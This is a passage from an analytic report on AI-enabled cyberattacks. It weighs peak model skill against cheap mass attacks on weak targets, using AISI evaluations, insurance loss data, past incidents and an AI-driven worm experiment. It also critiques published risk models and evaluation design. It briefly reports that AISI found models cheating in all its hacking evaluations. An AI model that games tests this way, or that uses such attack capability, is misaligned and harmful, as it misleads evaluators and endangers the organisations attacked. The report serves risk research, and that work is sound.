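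GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on tests of single skills at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones range, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on single skills but did worse on the range than a Claude model older and weaker than Opus 4.5. Open-weight models therefore seem to lag further on long operations than on single skills, although AISI considers its range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks.

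AISI also compared prices, using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Pair | Cost of a full-length range run | Cost per shared task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

At advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro did the shared tasks for about a forty-fifth of what Opus 4.5 cost. An attacker's real costs could differ from these prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers. But the gap is so large that an attacker with many easy targets would have little reason to pay for the better model. This is consistent with attackers choosing a DeepSeek model for the cheap attacks on retailers.

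The difference between models grows with the difficulty of the task. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two best models did so in 6 and 7. The leading models managed to run their own code using an average of 20 of the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 never did.

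A low price can make up for a low success rate if the attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts costs less per success than one that succeeds seven times in ten, as long as each attempt costs less than a seventh as much. But it would need more attempts, and in a monitored network each failure gives someone another chance to notice. A lower price would not have helped on the Chrome flaws, where Kimi K3 had no successes.

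## Whether easy break-ins can add up to a catastrophe

Attacks on weak targets could make up nearly all break-ins and still cause only a small part of the harm. An agent that takes $5,000 from each of 10,000 small firms does $50 million of damage, whereas a single attack on one company can cost more than $1 billion. People who think peak skill drives the risk can therefore accept that cheap agents break into many weak systems, but argue that this explains how many incidents happen rather than how bad the worst ones are.

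Loss data suggest that a few extreme events cause much of the harm. Past disasters give less support to the idea that such events require rare skill.

### Why a few losses dominate the total

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers about 38,000 American insurance claims with recorded losses, from 2019 to 2025. Half cost more than $83,000, a tenth more than $920,000, and 2.5% more than $5 million. In 1,000 such claims, the 25 largest would total at least $125 million and the 500 smallest at most $41.5 million. Verizon withholds the average but says it is seven figures, or at least 12 times the median. The true ratio is probably higher, because claims can leave out the part of a very large loss that exceeds the policy's limit.

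Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but common enough to matter. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, looked at events that hit several organisations at once. They found more than 150 in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and ranked them by number of victims, as a stand-in for cost. The larger events fitted a power law:

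chance of at least x victims = a constant × x^(–0.74)

Under this formula, an event ten times as large is only about 5.5 times as rare, so the largest events account for the most victims. For every 30 events with about 10 victims each, there would be five or six with about 100 and one with about 1,000. The 30 small events would have about 300 victims in all, the middle group about 550, and the single large event about 1,000.

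*Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) reports almost the same exponent, 0.7, for the number of people whose personal data was lost in each breach. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reports that losses between 2008 and 2020 had such heavy tails that their distribution has no finite average. The average of recorded losses keeps rising as data accumulate, because eventually a new event is far larger than any before it.

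These curves are much less reliable beyond the largest event in the data. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in their records would happen every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years. Another common curve, the lognormal, fitted their data about as well and implies that giant events are much rarer. All the claims in their data date from before criminals had capable agents.

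Heavy-tailed losses support the weak-target view because each extra break-in is another chance of a disaster. An attacker who breaks into companies almost at random will occasionally hit one that thousands of others depend on. Maillart and Sornette calculate that, with a tail exponent of 0.7, total losses grow faster than the time over which they accumulate, so a period ten times as long would produce roughly 27 times the losses. Ten times as many breaches in one year would have the same effect.

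That calculation assumes the extra victims resemble the existing ones. But cheap agents may mostly add small firms, which have less to lose. In Verizon's data, the costliest 2.5% of claims start at about $1 million for companies with revenue under $25 million, and at about $22 million for those with revenue above $250 million. If AI multiplies break-ins only at small firms such as dental practices, the number of billion-dollar disasters may hardly change. The argument from frequency therefore holds only if trouble at a small or careless organisation can spread.

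### How past disasters began

The best-known cases include very easy break-ins and some of the most difficult ever discovered.

| Event | Way in | Skill needed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Several zero-days | Very high | Destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges |
| Mirai, 2016 | Default passwords on cameras and routers | Low | Major websites unreachable for hours |
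| WannaCry, 2017 | Leaked exploit for a flaw that had a patch | Very high to create the exploit, much lower to reuse it | About $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, then the same exploit and stolen passwords | High | About $10 billion |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Tampered update to network-management software | Very high | Spies inside nine US agencies and about 100 companies |
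| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Stolen password, no second login step | Low to get in | Main fuel pipeline to the US Southeast shut for days |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Zero-day in a file-transfer product | High to find the flaw, low for each further victim | Data stolen from over 2,000 organisations |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Stolen login details, no second login step | Low to get in | Payments to US hospitals and pharmacies disrupted for weeks |

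Colonial Pipeline is the clearest example of an easy break-in at an important company. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that the hackers had used one stolen password on an old remote-access system, according to Insurance Journal's *Hackers Only Needed a Single Password to Disrupt Colonial Pipeline, CEO Testifies* (2021). The attackers didn't need to know how to operate a pipeline, because they locked office computers and the company then shut down the pipeline as a precaution. Colonial paid the ransom and received an unlocking tool, which Blount called "not a perfect tool", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Portman Presses President and CEO of Colonial Pipeline on Gaps in Cybersecurity*.

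Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims and payments, had a similar weakness. Attackers logged in to a remote-access page, spent nine days inside the network and then locked the company's systems. Many hospitals, doctors and pharmacies couldn't get paid, and data on about 190 million people leaked.

An attack can be hard even when the break-in is easy. Experienced ransomware gangs attacked both companies, and the researchers who defined "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" use Colonial as an example of what a criminal syndicate can do. These cases show that a disaster can happen without a zero-day, but not that a beginner could have caused one in 2021 or 2024. However, agents have since taken over much of the work that follows a break-in.

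WannaCry, which struck in May 2017, depended on both rare skill and weak targets. The skill came from America's National Security Agency, which had found the flaw and built the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March and the exploit leaked in April, so most of the victims could have prevented the attack by installing an update. The British health service cancelled about 19,000 appointments, and some hospitals had to send ambulances elsewhere.

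NotPetya, which the Russian military released in June, used the same exploit but needed more skill. Its makers first broke into an accounting-software company and tampered with the company's updates. The program also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to enter others, so a company that had installed the patch could still lose its network.

Famous cases may give a misleading picture, so it helps to look at all the large losses from one period. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) examines 103 extreme losses from 2015 to 2019, with a median of $47 million and a total of $18 billion. Attacks on login details played a part in 46 of these events, which cost $10 billion. In 22 events, which cost about $8 billion, attackers exploited known, patchable flaws. An event can belong to both groups. Many extreme losses evidently involved the same weaknesses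 as ordinary incidents.

But state-linked groups caused 43% of the losses with only one in five of those events, which suggests that well-resourced attackers do more damage per attack. Much of that share comes from NotPetya, which Cyentia records as a $3.5 billion loss. Without it, the state-linked share of losses would fall to about 30%. The use of stolen login details also doesn't reliably indicate an easy attack, since skilled spies steal passwords too.

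Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) goes back further and estimates the losses from 24 events since 1998 that each hit many organisations and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Four programs, SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and ILOVEYOU, account for about 61% of the total. They spread by email between 2000 and 2004, mostly because people opened attachments. A student in the Philippines wrote ILOVEYOU. If the estimates are roughly right, the most expensive attacks in history took much less skill than SolarWinds.

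These loss estimates may be wrong. Many come from popular articles that give no method, and for eight events the only source is a single consultancy that critics accused of exaggeration. Johansmeyer calls his figure for one early virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* explains that published estimates for MOVEit range from $1 billion to $15.8 billion, and that he chose the lower one after private conversations with insurance executives. His $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare comes from an early forecast, and its parent company later put the cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion.

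The early email attacks are also a poor guide to the present. In Johansmeyer's data, 82% of the losses came before 2005, when mail programs and operating systems had far weaker protection. Even so, the largest event cost $73 billion in 2025 dollars, well short of the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb cyber disasters, and notes that natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone.

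However, a ranking by financial loss leaves out much of what concerns people who worry about peak skill. His list omits SolarWinds, which gave spies access to government email, and Stuxnet, which destroyed industrial equipment.

### A supplier and its clients

A company with an ordinary budget and modest security may hold the data or passwords of hundreds of other companies. Someone who breaks into it can reach clients whose own defences are good, or stop a service they all need. In 2024, for example, a ransomware attack on CDK Global, whose software runs car dealerships, cost American dealers about $1 billion.

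Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examines 50 of the largest incidents that spread from one organisation to others. The median incident cost $90 million and affected 31 other organisations, and the largest affected 800. Attacks on login details contributed to half of the incidents, and that half accounted for 68% of the recorded losses. Losses were highest, at $7.4 billion, where the damage spread through tampered software. Tampering with software usually takes more skill than logging in with a stolen password. These were the largest cases, so a typical supplier's clients face much less danger.

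Claims data seem to disagree about how much this route matters. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that, in figures from the broker Willis, incidents at suppliers account for 42% of ransomware notifications but only 5% of the cost. In Verizon's data, incidents involving faulty or malicious software from a supplier make up only 2% of claims, but the most extreme ones cost more than $100 million each. The two sources count different kinds of incident, and both count each client's claim separately. If 1,000 clients of one supplier lose $100,000 each, a table of claims shows 1,000 small losses instead of one $100 million event.

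### Many organisations with one weakness

Thousands of unconnected organisations can also be hit at once because they run the same product. This happened without an attacker in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers, grounded flights and cost about $1.7 billion by Johansmeyer's estimate. The damage depended on how many important machines had the software and how long they took to repair.

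A criminal could do something similar with a zero-day, which can breach careful organisations as well as careless ones, as MOVEit showed. This reach is the clearest advantage of peak skill. In Verizon's insurance claims data, the largest losses rose sharply in 2023, and Verizon suggests this may be because ransomware campaigns used many zero-days that year. The 2023 data also contained more than twice as many claims on policies that cover only very large losses, which could explain some of the rise.

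AI may add a new shared weakness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses many businesses whose agents run on the same model. Separate mistakes tend to average out as the number of agents grows, but a flaw in the shared model affects all of them, so adding more agents doesn't reduce that risk. It also makes the model a more attractive target, because the attacker's reward grows while the effort needed to find a flaw may stay the same. This is a theoretical result with illustrative numbers, and no disaster has yet followed this pattern.

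### Many small victims at once

Three young Americans wrote Mirai, a program that broke into cameras, routers and similar devices by trying about 60 common factory logins. At its peak it controlled roughly 600,000 of them. Someone used Mirai-infected devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and users in parts of the United States and Europe couldn't reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours. The owner of a hijacked camera lost almost nothing, so hardly any of these devices would appear in breach statistics or insurance claims.

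Small thefts can also add up to a very large sum. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* counts about 3,000 publicly reported significant incidents each quarter, with a median loss of almost $3 million. If each incident cost that much, one quarter's total would be about $9 billion, nearly as much as NotPetya cost. This comparison is rough because large losses are more likely to become public, and the median claim in Verizon's data is far smaller.

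Whether many break-ins add up to a catastrophe also depends on their timing. When one hospital loses its computers, ambulances can take patients to another. If 50 hospitals in a region lost theirs in the same week, patients would have nowhere nearby to go, and the few specialists who rebuild networks couldn't help everyone. Agents make such a week more likely because they can attack many organisations in parallel, without needing a person for each break-in. None of the criminal campaigns described so far has come close to causing disruption on that scale.

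Henderson and colleagues think people's reactions may also make the largest events rarer than their curve implies. They note that as news of NotPetya spread, companies it hadn't reached began switching off their computers.

### An AI-driven worm on a test network

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The WannaCry worm, like earlier ones, could use only the attacks its makers had built in, so installing one patch stopped it from spreading to a machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could instead choose an attack for each machine it reached.

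The researchers released their worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and let it run for a week each time. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The machines had ordinary weaknesses, such as default passwords and known vulnerabilities. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one high-end chip and was far from the best available in 2026.

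The worm also exploited flaws made public after the model's training ended. Given published information about three recent flaws, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Overall, fewer than half of its attempts to take over a machine worked, but its copies kept trying.

This is direct evidence that an agent of modest skill can spread widely through weak targets without a zero-day, and that patching one vulnerability wouldn't stop it. The agent runs on its victims' computers, so its maker pays nothing for each new infection and no AI company can cut it off.

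The test network strongly favoured the worm, though. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Real networks are often divided into separate parts, and many of their machines have no easy way in. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the worm would find a few weak machines among many strong ones. The worm was also slower than WannaCry, which infected hundreds of thousands of machines within days. It took about five days to reach half the test network, and the researchers hadn't tried to hide it, so a security team would have had time to notice.

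### Attacks that still need rare skill

Stuxnet's makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, had to reach computers that weren't connected to the internet, understand the controllers that ran Iran's centrifuges, and damage the machines while operators saw normal readings. An agent that tried default passwords on a million routers would have come no closer to doing this. That approach probably wouldn't help it break into the best-protected weapons laboratories and military networks either.

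Staying hidden is a separate skill. A ransomware gang has to go unnoticed only for days, until it demands money, while spies may need months or years. The group behind the SolarWinds hack, which the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, entered the company's network in 2019 and went undiscovered until December 2020. About 18,000 customers received the tampered update, but the group went further into only a small fraction of their networks, which helped it stay hidden. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was no better at staying hidden than its predecessor, despite its other gains.

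A country that wanted to cause blackouts at the start of a war would have to break into power companies in advance and keep its access until then. Mass break-ins with well-known methods might get it into some of them, but each easily detected attempt would also give defenders a reason to look for intruders.

Even so, the SolarWinds spies used simple methods where those were enough. The acting head of CISA said in early 2021 that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, and that the spies had entered some organisations by guessing passwords or exploiting badly configured cloud accounts. Better passwords and settings might have protected those organisations, but they wouldn't have kept the spies out of the agencies that had installed a genuine, signed update from a trusted supplier.

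## How published risk models treat the population of targets

Comparing a million easy break-ins with one highly skilled attack requires measuring both in the same units. Researchers have started to do this with risk models, which combine how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The published models mostly assume that attackers have plenty of weak systems to choose from, so they can't show how the harm would change if there were more or fewer of these systems.

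### Ransomware at a medium-sized company

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the expected harm in a year:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these values assuming AI gives attackers no useful help, then estimated how each would change if attackers had AI models with particular benchmark scores.

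The most detailed scenario involves gangs of about ten people, at level 3 on RAND's scale, who use ransomware supplied by a larger criminal group. The gangs attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get in through known vulnerabilities in internet-facing software, copy the company's data, lock its files and demand a ransom.

Murray and colleagues began their count of gangs with about 700 customers of ransomware suppliers. They then estimated what share of these customers work in teams of ten, attack companies of this size and use these methods. This gave about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. The 700 customers came from only eight of the roughly 80 suppliers that the researchers estimate exist.

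They estimate that each gang makes 200 attempts a year. An attempt takes about five days of one person's work on average, because half of all attempts fail within a day while a complete attack takes ten. With six members attacking and some time lost to coordination, a gang could make about 150 attempts a year. Working back from past successes gave 350, assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed. Using the researchers' own estimate of 6.4% would raise that to about 550.

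The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of nine steps, starting with getting in (60%) and running malicious code (50%), and ending with locking the files (80%):

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the total is:

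10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

This figure comes from multiplying the most likely values together. The true average is probably higher, because the number of gangs could be as high as 40 but cannot be below zero.

As a check, the researchers calculated the ransom income that their numbers imply. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these gangs, they would collect about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that victims reportedly paid in 2024. This suggests the overall scale is plausible. But a gang that made twice as many attempts and succeeded half as often would earn the same, so the check can't confirm the number of attempts or the success rate separately.

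### An unlimited supply of victims

This calculation doesn't include the number of vulnerable companies. Murray and colleagues decided that the gangs wouldn't run out of victims, because there are tens of millions of small and medium-sized businesses and many are slow to install updates. Their model also treats the search for a victim as certain to succeed. The 60% chance of getting in applies only once a gang has found a company with a vulnerable application.

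This simplification is sensible for gangs of people. Ten gangs together make 2,000 attempts a year, and they would run out of working hours long before they ran out of companies to attack. If half of the vulnerable companies installed their updates, the gangs could still make 2,000 attempts on the other half.

AI agents make the simplification harder to defend. The hacker who used Cairn tried more than 1,200 online shops in about three weeks, six times as many attempts as a ten-person gang makes in a year in the scenario. The comparison is rough because breaking into a web shop is usually less work than locking a whole company's files. But if many criminals could work at that pace, they might run short of suitable victims, and the number of weak systems would then limit the harm.

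The same omission affects the argument for peak skill. If a zero-day made many well-run companies easy to enter, each gang in this scenario would still make 200 attempts and get in 60% of the time, unless somebody changed those numbers by hand.

The choice of scenarios also leaves out some weak targets. Murray and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that had been common in the past and removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. Yet Censys had found that anyone could operate water-system controls in hundreds of American towns without a password. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related technical problem. If nobody carries out a certain kind of attack today, its starting value is zero, and multiplying it to account for AI still gives zero.

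### Careless and careful companies

In the scenario, every victim has the same level of defence. The companies generally have good basic security, apart from the software flaw that lets the gang in. The scenario accounts for differences between companies only through averages, such as the share of medium-sized companies that use two-factor login (34%).

Multiplying the average success rates of each step can underestimate an attacker's chance of success if the same companies are weak at every step. Suppose half of all companies are careless, and an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of two steps against them. Against the other half, which are careful, the chance is 10% at each step. The average chance at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives a success rate of 25%. The true rate is 41%, because nine out of ten attacks that get past the first step are against careless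 companies, where the second step is also likely to succeed.

Murray and colleagues define the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded, which would avoid this error if their estimates fully reflected that condition. But many of the statistics behind their starting values describe companies in general, so the 6.4% may be too low.

### What AI changed in the estimates

The researchers used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to estimate the effect of AI. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers described the hardest task an AI model could solve and asked what that implied for each number in the scenario. Nine security experts gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario alone, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts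 for the other eight scenarios.

Claude also made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The table shows the most likely values, rounded:

| | No useful AI | Best AI of autumn 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
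| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking files | 80% | 82% | 84% |

These values come from wide, lopsided ranges, so multiplying them would not give a reliable total. For example, the estimated chance of getting in with the best AI of autumn 2025 ranged from 18% to 93%. The human experts expected much larger increases in harm than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

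Some of the links to the benchmarks are weak. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well a gang could lock files. They admit that the ransom may have little to do with either benchmark. The best model in the study solved 55% of Cybench, but several models have since solved all of it, so the right-hand column no longer describes the future for that benchmark.

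The small increase in attempts now looks doubtful too. It rests on a language model's guesses from 2025, and the campaigns of autumn 2026 are better evidence of how many attempts one person with agents can make. Claude's reasons for the small increase included a lack of infrastructure and the risk of attracting the police. Attempts per attacker were not the largest source of added harm in any of the nine scenarios, which, if correct, would count against the view that AI matters mainly by making attacks easy to repeat.

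Claude's imaginary experts thought that an attacker's success in moving through a victim's network depended more on the network's layout than on the attacker's skill. They reasoned similarly about locking files, where good backups can defeat even a very capable attacker. If they were right, the mix of well-built and badly built networks should be one of the most important inputs, but the scenario holds it fixed.

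### Skill levels and uplift

Murray and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attacker's skill and the uplift from AI across the nine scenarios, which cover all five levels of attacker on RAND's scale. With the AI of 2025, harm increased in seven scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. It decreased in the other two, ransomware against large companies and spying by a top state.

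This is weak evidence because the attackers at each level differed in their victims and methods as well as their skill. The two decreases are also suspect. The researchers attribute them partly to Claude's prediction that AI tools would hinder such attackers, and partly to its tendency to give narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the averages.

Two pairs of scenarios come closer to a fair test because they keep the type of attacker the same but vary the target's size. In the ransomware pair, AI increased successful attacks much more for smaller companies than for large ones. In the infrastructure pair, AI drew more attackers towards large facilities, but successful attacks still rose more at small ones. This agrees with the view that AI mostly adds harm to weaker targets, though size is only a rough guide to weakness and these estimates also came from Claude.

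### A model that counts attempts

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to compare AI companies' safety policies. It multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage for attackers ranging from low-skilled criminals to states, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. It also adjusts the result for who can use the AI model, since a model anyone can download may do more harm than one available only to approved customers.

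The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose the other values as illustrations. They calculate that to keep the extra harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. This implies that public release would cause roughly $67 billion of extra harm a year. A different starting estimate would change that figure in proportion.

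Anterola and colleagues' risk model also leaves out weak systems, because it counts attempts rather than the systems available to attack. For ransomware gangs, they take the chance of success at each step from Murray and colleagues, who assume the gang has already found a vulnerable company. They prefer to measure an AI model's ability with The Last Ones, which starts the attacker from a fixed point and so doesn't test how many real networks the AI model could enter.

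The models also keep the damage from each successful attack the same with and without AI, so ten times as many successful attacks of a given kind would do ten times as much harm. That estimate could be too high or too low, depending on who the extra victims are.

### Networks of probabilities

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of connected variables, or nodes. Each node has several possible states, each with a probability. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the probabilities of the second. The calculation by Murray and colleagues is also a Bayesian network, but a simpler and less flexible one in which every step either succeeds or fails.

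A made-up network with two nodes shows how evidence changes the probabilities. The first node is whether an AI model can write phishing emails as well as an expert, which starts at 30%. The second is whether an employee opens the email, with a 20% chance if the model writes that well and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance of opening is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%. If a test then shows that the model does write like an expert, the chance rises to 20%. If instead we know only that the employee opened the email, the probability that the model writes like an expert rises from 30% to about 63%, because 6 of the 9.5 percentage points come from the case where it does.

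A large network would work the same way with many more nodes, which researchers could fill in using test results, incident records or expert opinion. Where data are scarce, they can treat an expert's estimate like a small set of observations, and new data will gradually outweigh it.

Jackson and colleagues say that little or no data exist on incidents where attackers used AI, and that there is no standard way to turn a test score into a probability. They also lack a record of past outcomes to check a finished network against. Reports by security companies could fill some of the gaps, but these companies may exaggerate threats to sell protection.

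The paper also criticises AI companies' safety thresholds for concentrating on new and exceptional abilities, and warns that the thresholds could miss gradual changes in how attackers use ordinary techniques. This is close to the case for worrying about weak targets, but the paper's worked example is phishing, which exploits an employee's trust rather than an exposed system. The example has nodes for defences such as email filters but none for how many companies have an unpatched server, though researchers could in principle add one. It also doesn't produce an estimate of harm.

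### Predicting which flaws attackers will use

Outside AI research, people already use data on real systems to forecast attacks. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit each publicly listed software flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST updates the scores daily using a statistical model trained on past attempts. Its inputs include the flaw's age and whether attack code is public.

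The scores help a company decide what to fix first, but they don't measure the number of weak targets. A flaw with a 90% score might exist on 200 machines, and one with a 5% score on half a million. The scores also count attempts whether or not they work, and they cover only listed flaws, so a camera with a factory password doesn't appear.

AI could make these forecasts less accurate because they rely on past behaviour. If agents let attackers return to flaws they had long neglected, the scores would reflect this only after someone had recorded the new attacks.

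Insurers come closest to connecting exposure with harm. Many scan a business's internet-facing systems before offering it a policy, and can compare the results with later claims. They also use catastrophe models, which estimate how much they would pay if one attack or failure hit many customers who rely on the same product.

Cyber insurance models include the mix of weak and strong systems as an input, but only for the businesses they cover. They leave out most households and many of the smallest firms, and they count insured losses, not harms such as a cancelled operation or a stolen state secret. Many are also private, so outsiders can't check how much weight they give to scans of a firm's systems.

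*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which includes contributors from both AI projects that use Bayesian networks, argues that older methods for estimating cyber risk assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and can't represent an AI system that attacks by itself or quickly makes more flaws exploitable. One of these methods, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, combines how often threats occur, how likely they are to succeed and how much loss they cause.

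### What scan and breach data could add

None of these models combines counts of weak systems with test results for AI agents. The AI risk models use benchmark scores without counting targets, while insurers and the exploit scores use data about real systems or attacks without measuring what agents can do.

Scans could supply part of what is missing by showing roughly how many machines run a vulnerable version of a product, what kinds of network they are on and how quickly their owners upgrade. Even with errors in the counts, this data could test whether victims really are unlimited for a given kind of attack. If a scan found 3,000 vulnerable servers and agents could attack all of them in a week, the number of attempts could not keep growing for long.

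Breach and insurance records could show how attackers commonly get in and how widely losses vary. The range of losses matters because, as Murray and colleagues admit, experts are bad at allowing for rare, huge losses when they estimate an average. Records of failed attempts are much harder to find because attackers rarely report their failures and victims often don't notice them, so the success rate of real attacks is still largely a guess.

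Other inputs depend on people's decisions. Scans don't show what a server is worth to a criminal, and criminals' past choices are a poor guide to which servers they will attack once agents let them try every server with little effort.

Defenders will also change their behaviour. Murray and colleagues leave this out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say their scenarios could include it. When a ransomware gang's attacks pushed owners of one file-transfer product to upgrade, a model based on how those owners upgraded before the attacks would have predicted too many victims in the following months. A model based on their response to the gang might predict too few victims among machines that nobody maintains.

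## What each view implies for designing evaluations

The AI risk models rely on benchmark scores, so they can't be more informative than the tests behind them. Evaluators who think peak skill drives the risk want to know the hardest attack a model can carry out, while those who think weak targets drive it want to know how many ordinary systems an attacker could break into for a given amount of money. Counting easy break-ins requires different tasks, measurements and often models, and researchers have done much less of it.

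### Looking for the limit of a model's skill

When a model completes a task, evaluators know it can do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better tools, more time or clearer instructions. Evaluators who want to find peak skill therefore give the model the best tools they have, switch off its safeguards and let it work for a long time.

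Most tests cap the computing power an agent may use on a task, and the cap can greatly affect the result. When AISI raised its caps, models solved harder tasks, and the best models' apparent rate of improvement also changed. A model that fails with a $10 budget might succeed with $1,000, which a spy agency would pay for an important target.

Evaluators also need to keep updating the tasks. The 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench all date from after 2023, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but OpenAI still had to collect newer ones in case Astra had memorised some answers. Two models have already beaten AISI's hardened range, Zero Energy. The next range will probably need a security team that responds to alarms, as RAND recommended in June.

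Developers run these tests largely because their safety policies attach potentially expensive consequences to the results. Axios reported that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs of what Astra could do, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. A company that might have to stop work when a model reaches a threshold has good reason to measure carefully how close the model is.

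Someone also has to read what the agent did before treating a high score as evidence of skill. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, so a model may sometimes succeed through a shortcut that the designers overlooked.

### Counting the break-ins a budget can buy

If a model solves 60% of a random sample of tasks, it will probably solve about 60% of the rest of the set, but that result doesn't support statistical predictions about other kinds of tasks. To predict how an agent would do across the internet, an evaluator would need simulated targets that resemble a random sample of exposed systems. Some would have default passwords, many would be fully patched, and others would hold nothing worth stealing.

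None of the tests described so far uses such a sample. Luo and colleagues put a known vulnerability on each of their 300 servers. Liu and colleagues came somewhat closer by adding machines with no planted weakness to their simulated networks. However, they chose the mix to make the networks realistic and difficult, and did not try to match real proportions.

Methods for measuring cost are further along. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares models on Cybench and on exercises in which they investigate an intrusion. It reports cost and success together, and checks whether a larger budget per task would have changed the score. For the investigations, it also counts the cost of outside tools. The same accounting would work for simple break-ins, though measuring cost per success across many kinds of target takes many runs. AISI has released a program that could reduce the expense by ending repeat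 runs of a test once the estimate is precise enough.

An evaluator interested in weak targets would also avoid telling the agent where to look. When Wiz Research and Irregular withheld the specific target, success fell and costs rose. Liu and colleagues' benchmark similarly tests agents with and without hints about where the flaws are. But even without hints, the agent gets the application's address, while a criminal willing to attack anyone starts with a long list of addresses, most of them useless to him.

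Who uses the agent in an evaluation also matters. RAND thinks it is reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". Researchers could test this by giving agents to novices and seeing whether they succeed, which RAND's study of agents didn't do.

Criminals attacking easy targets may well use last year's cheapest model, so an evaluator should test that model as carefully as the newest one. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly when comparing them with closed ones, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. An evaluator who spends months building tools for a new model but uses standard ones for the cheap model will exaggerate the gap between them.

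### Google DeepMind's search for expensive stages

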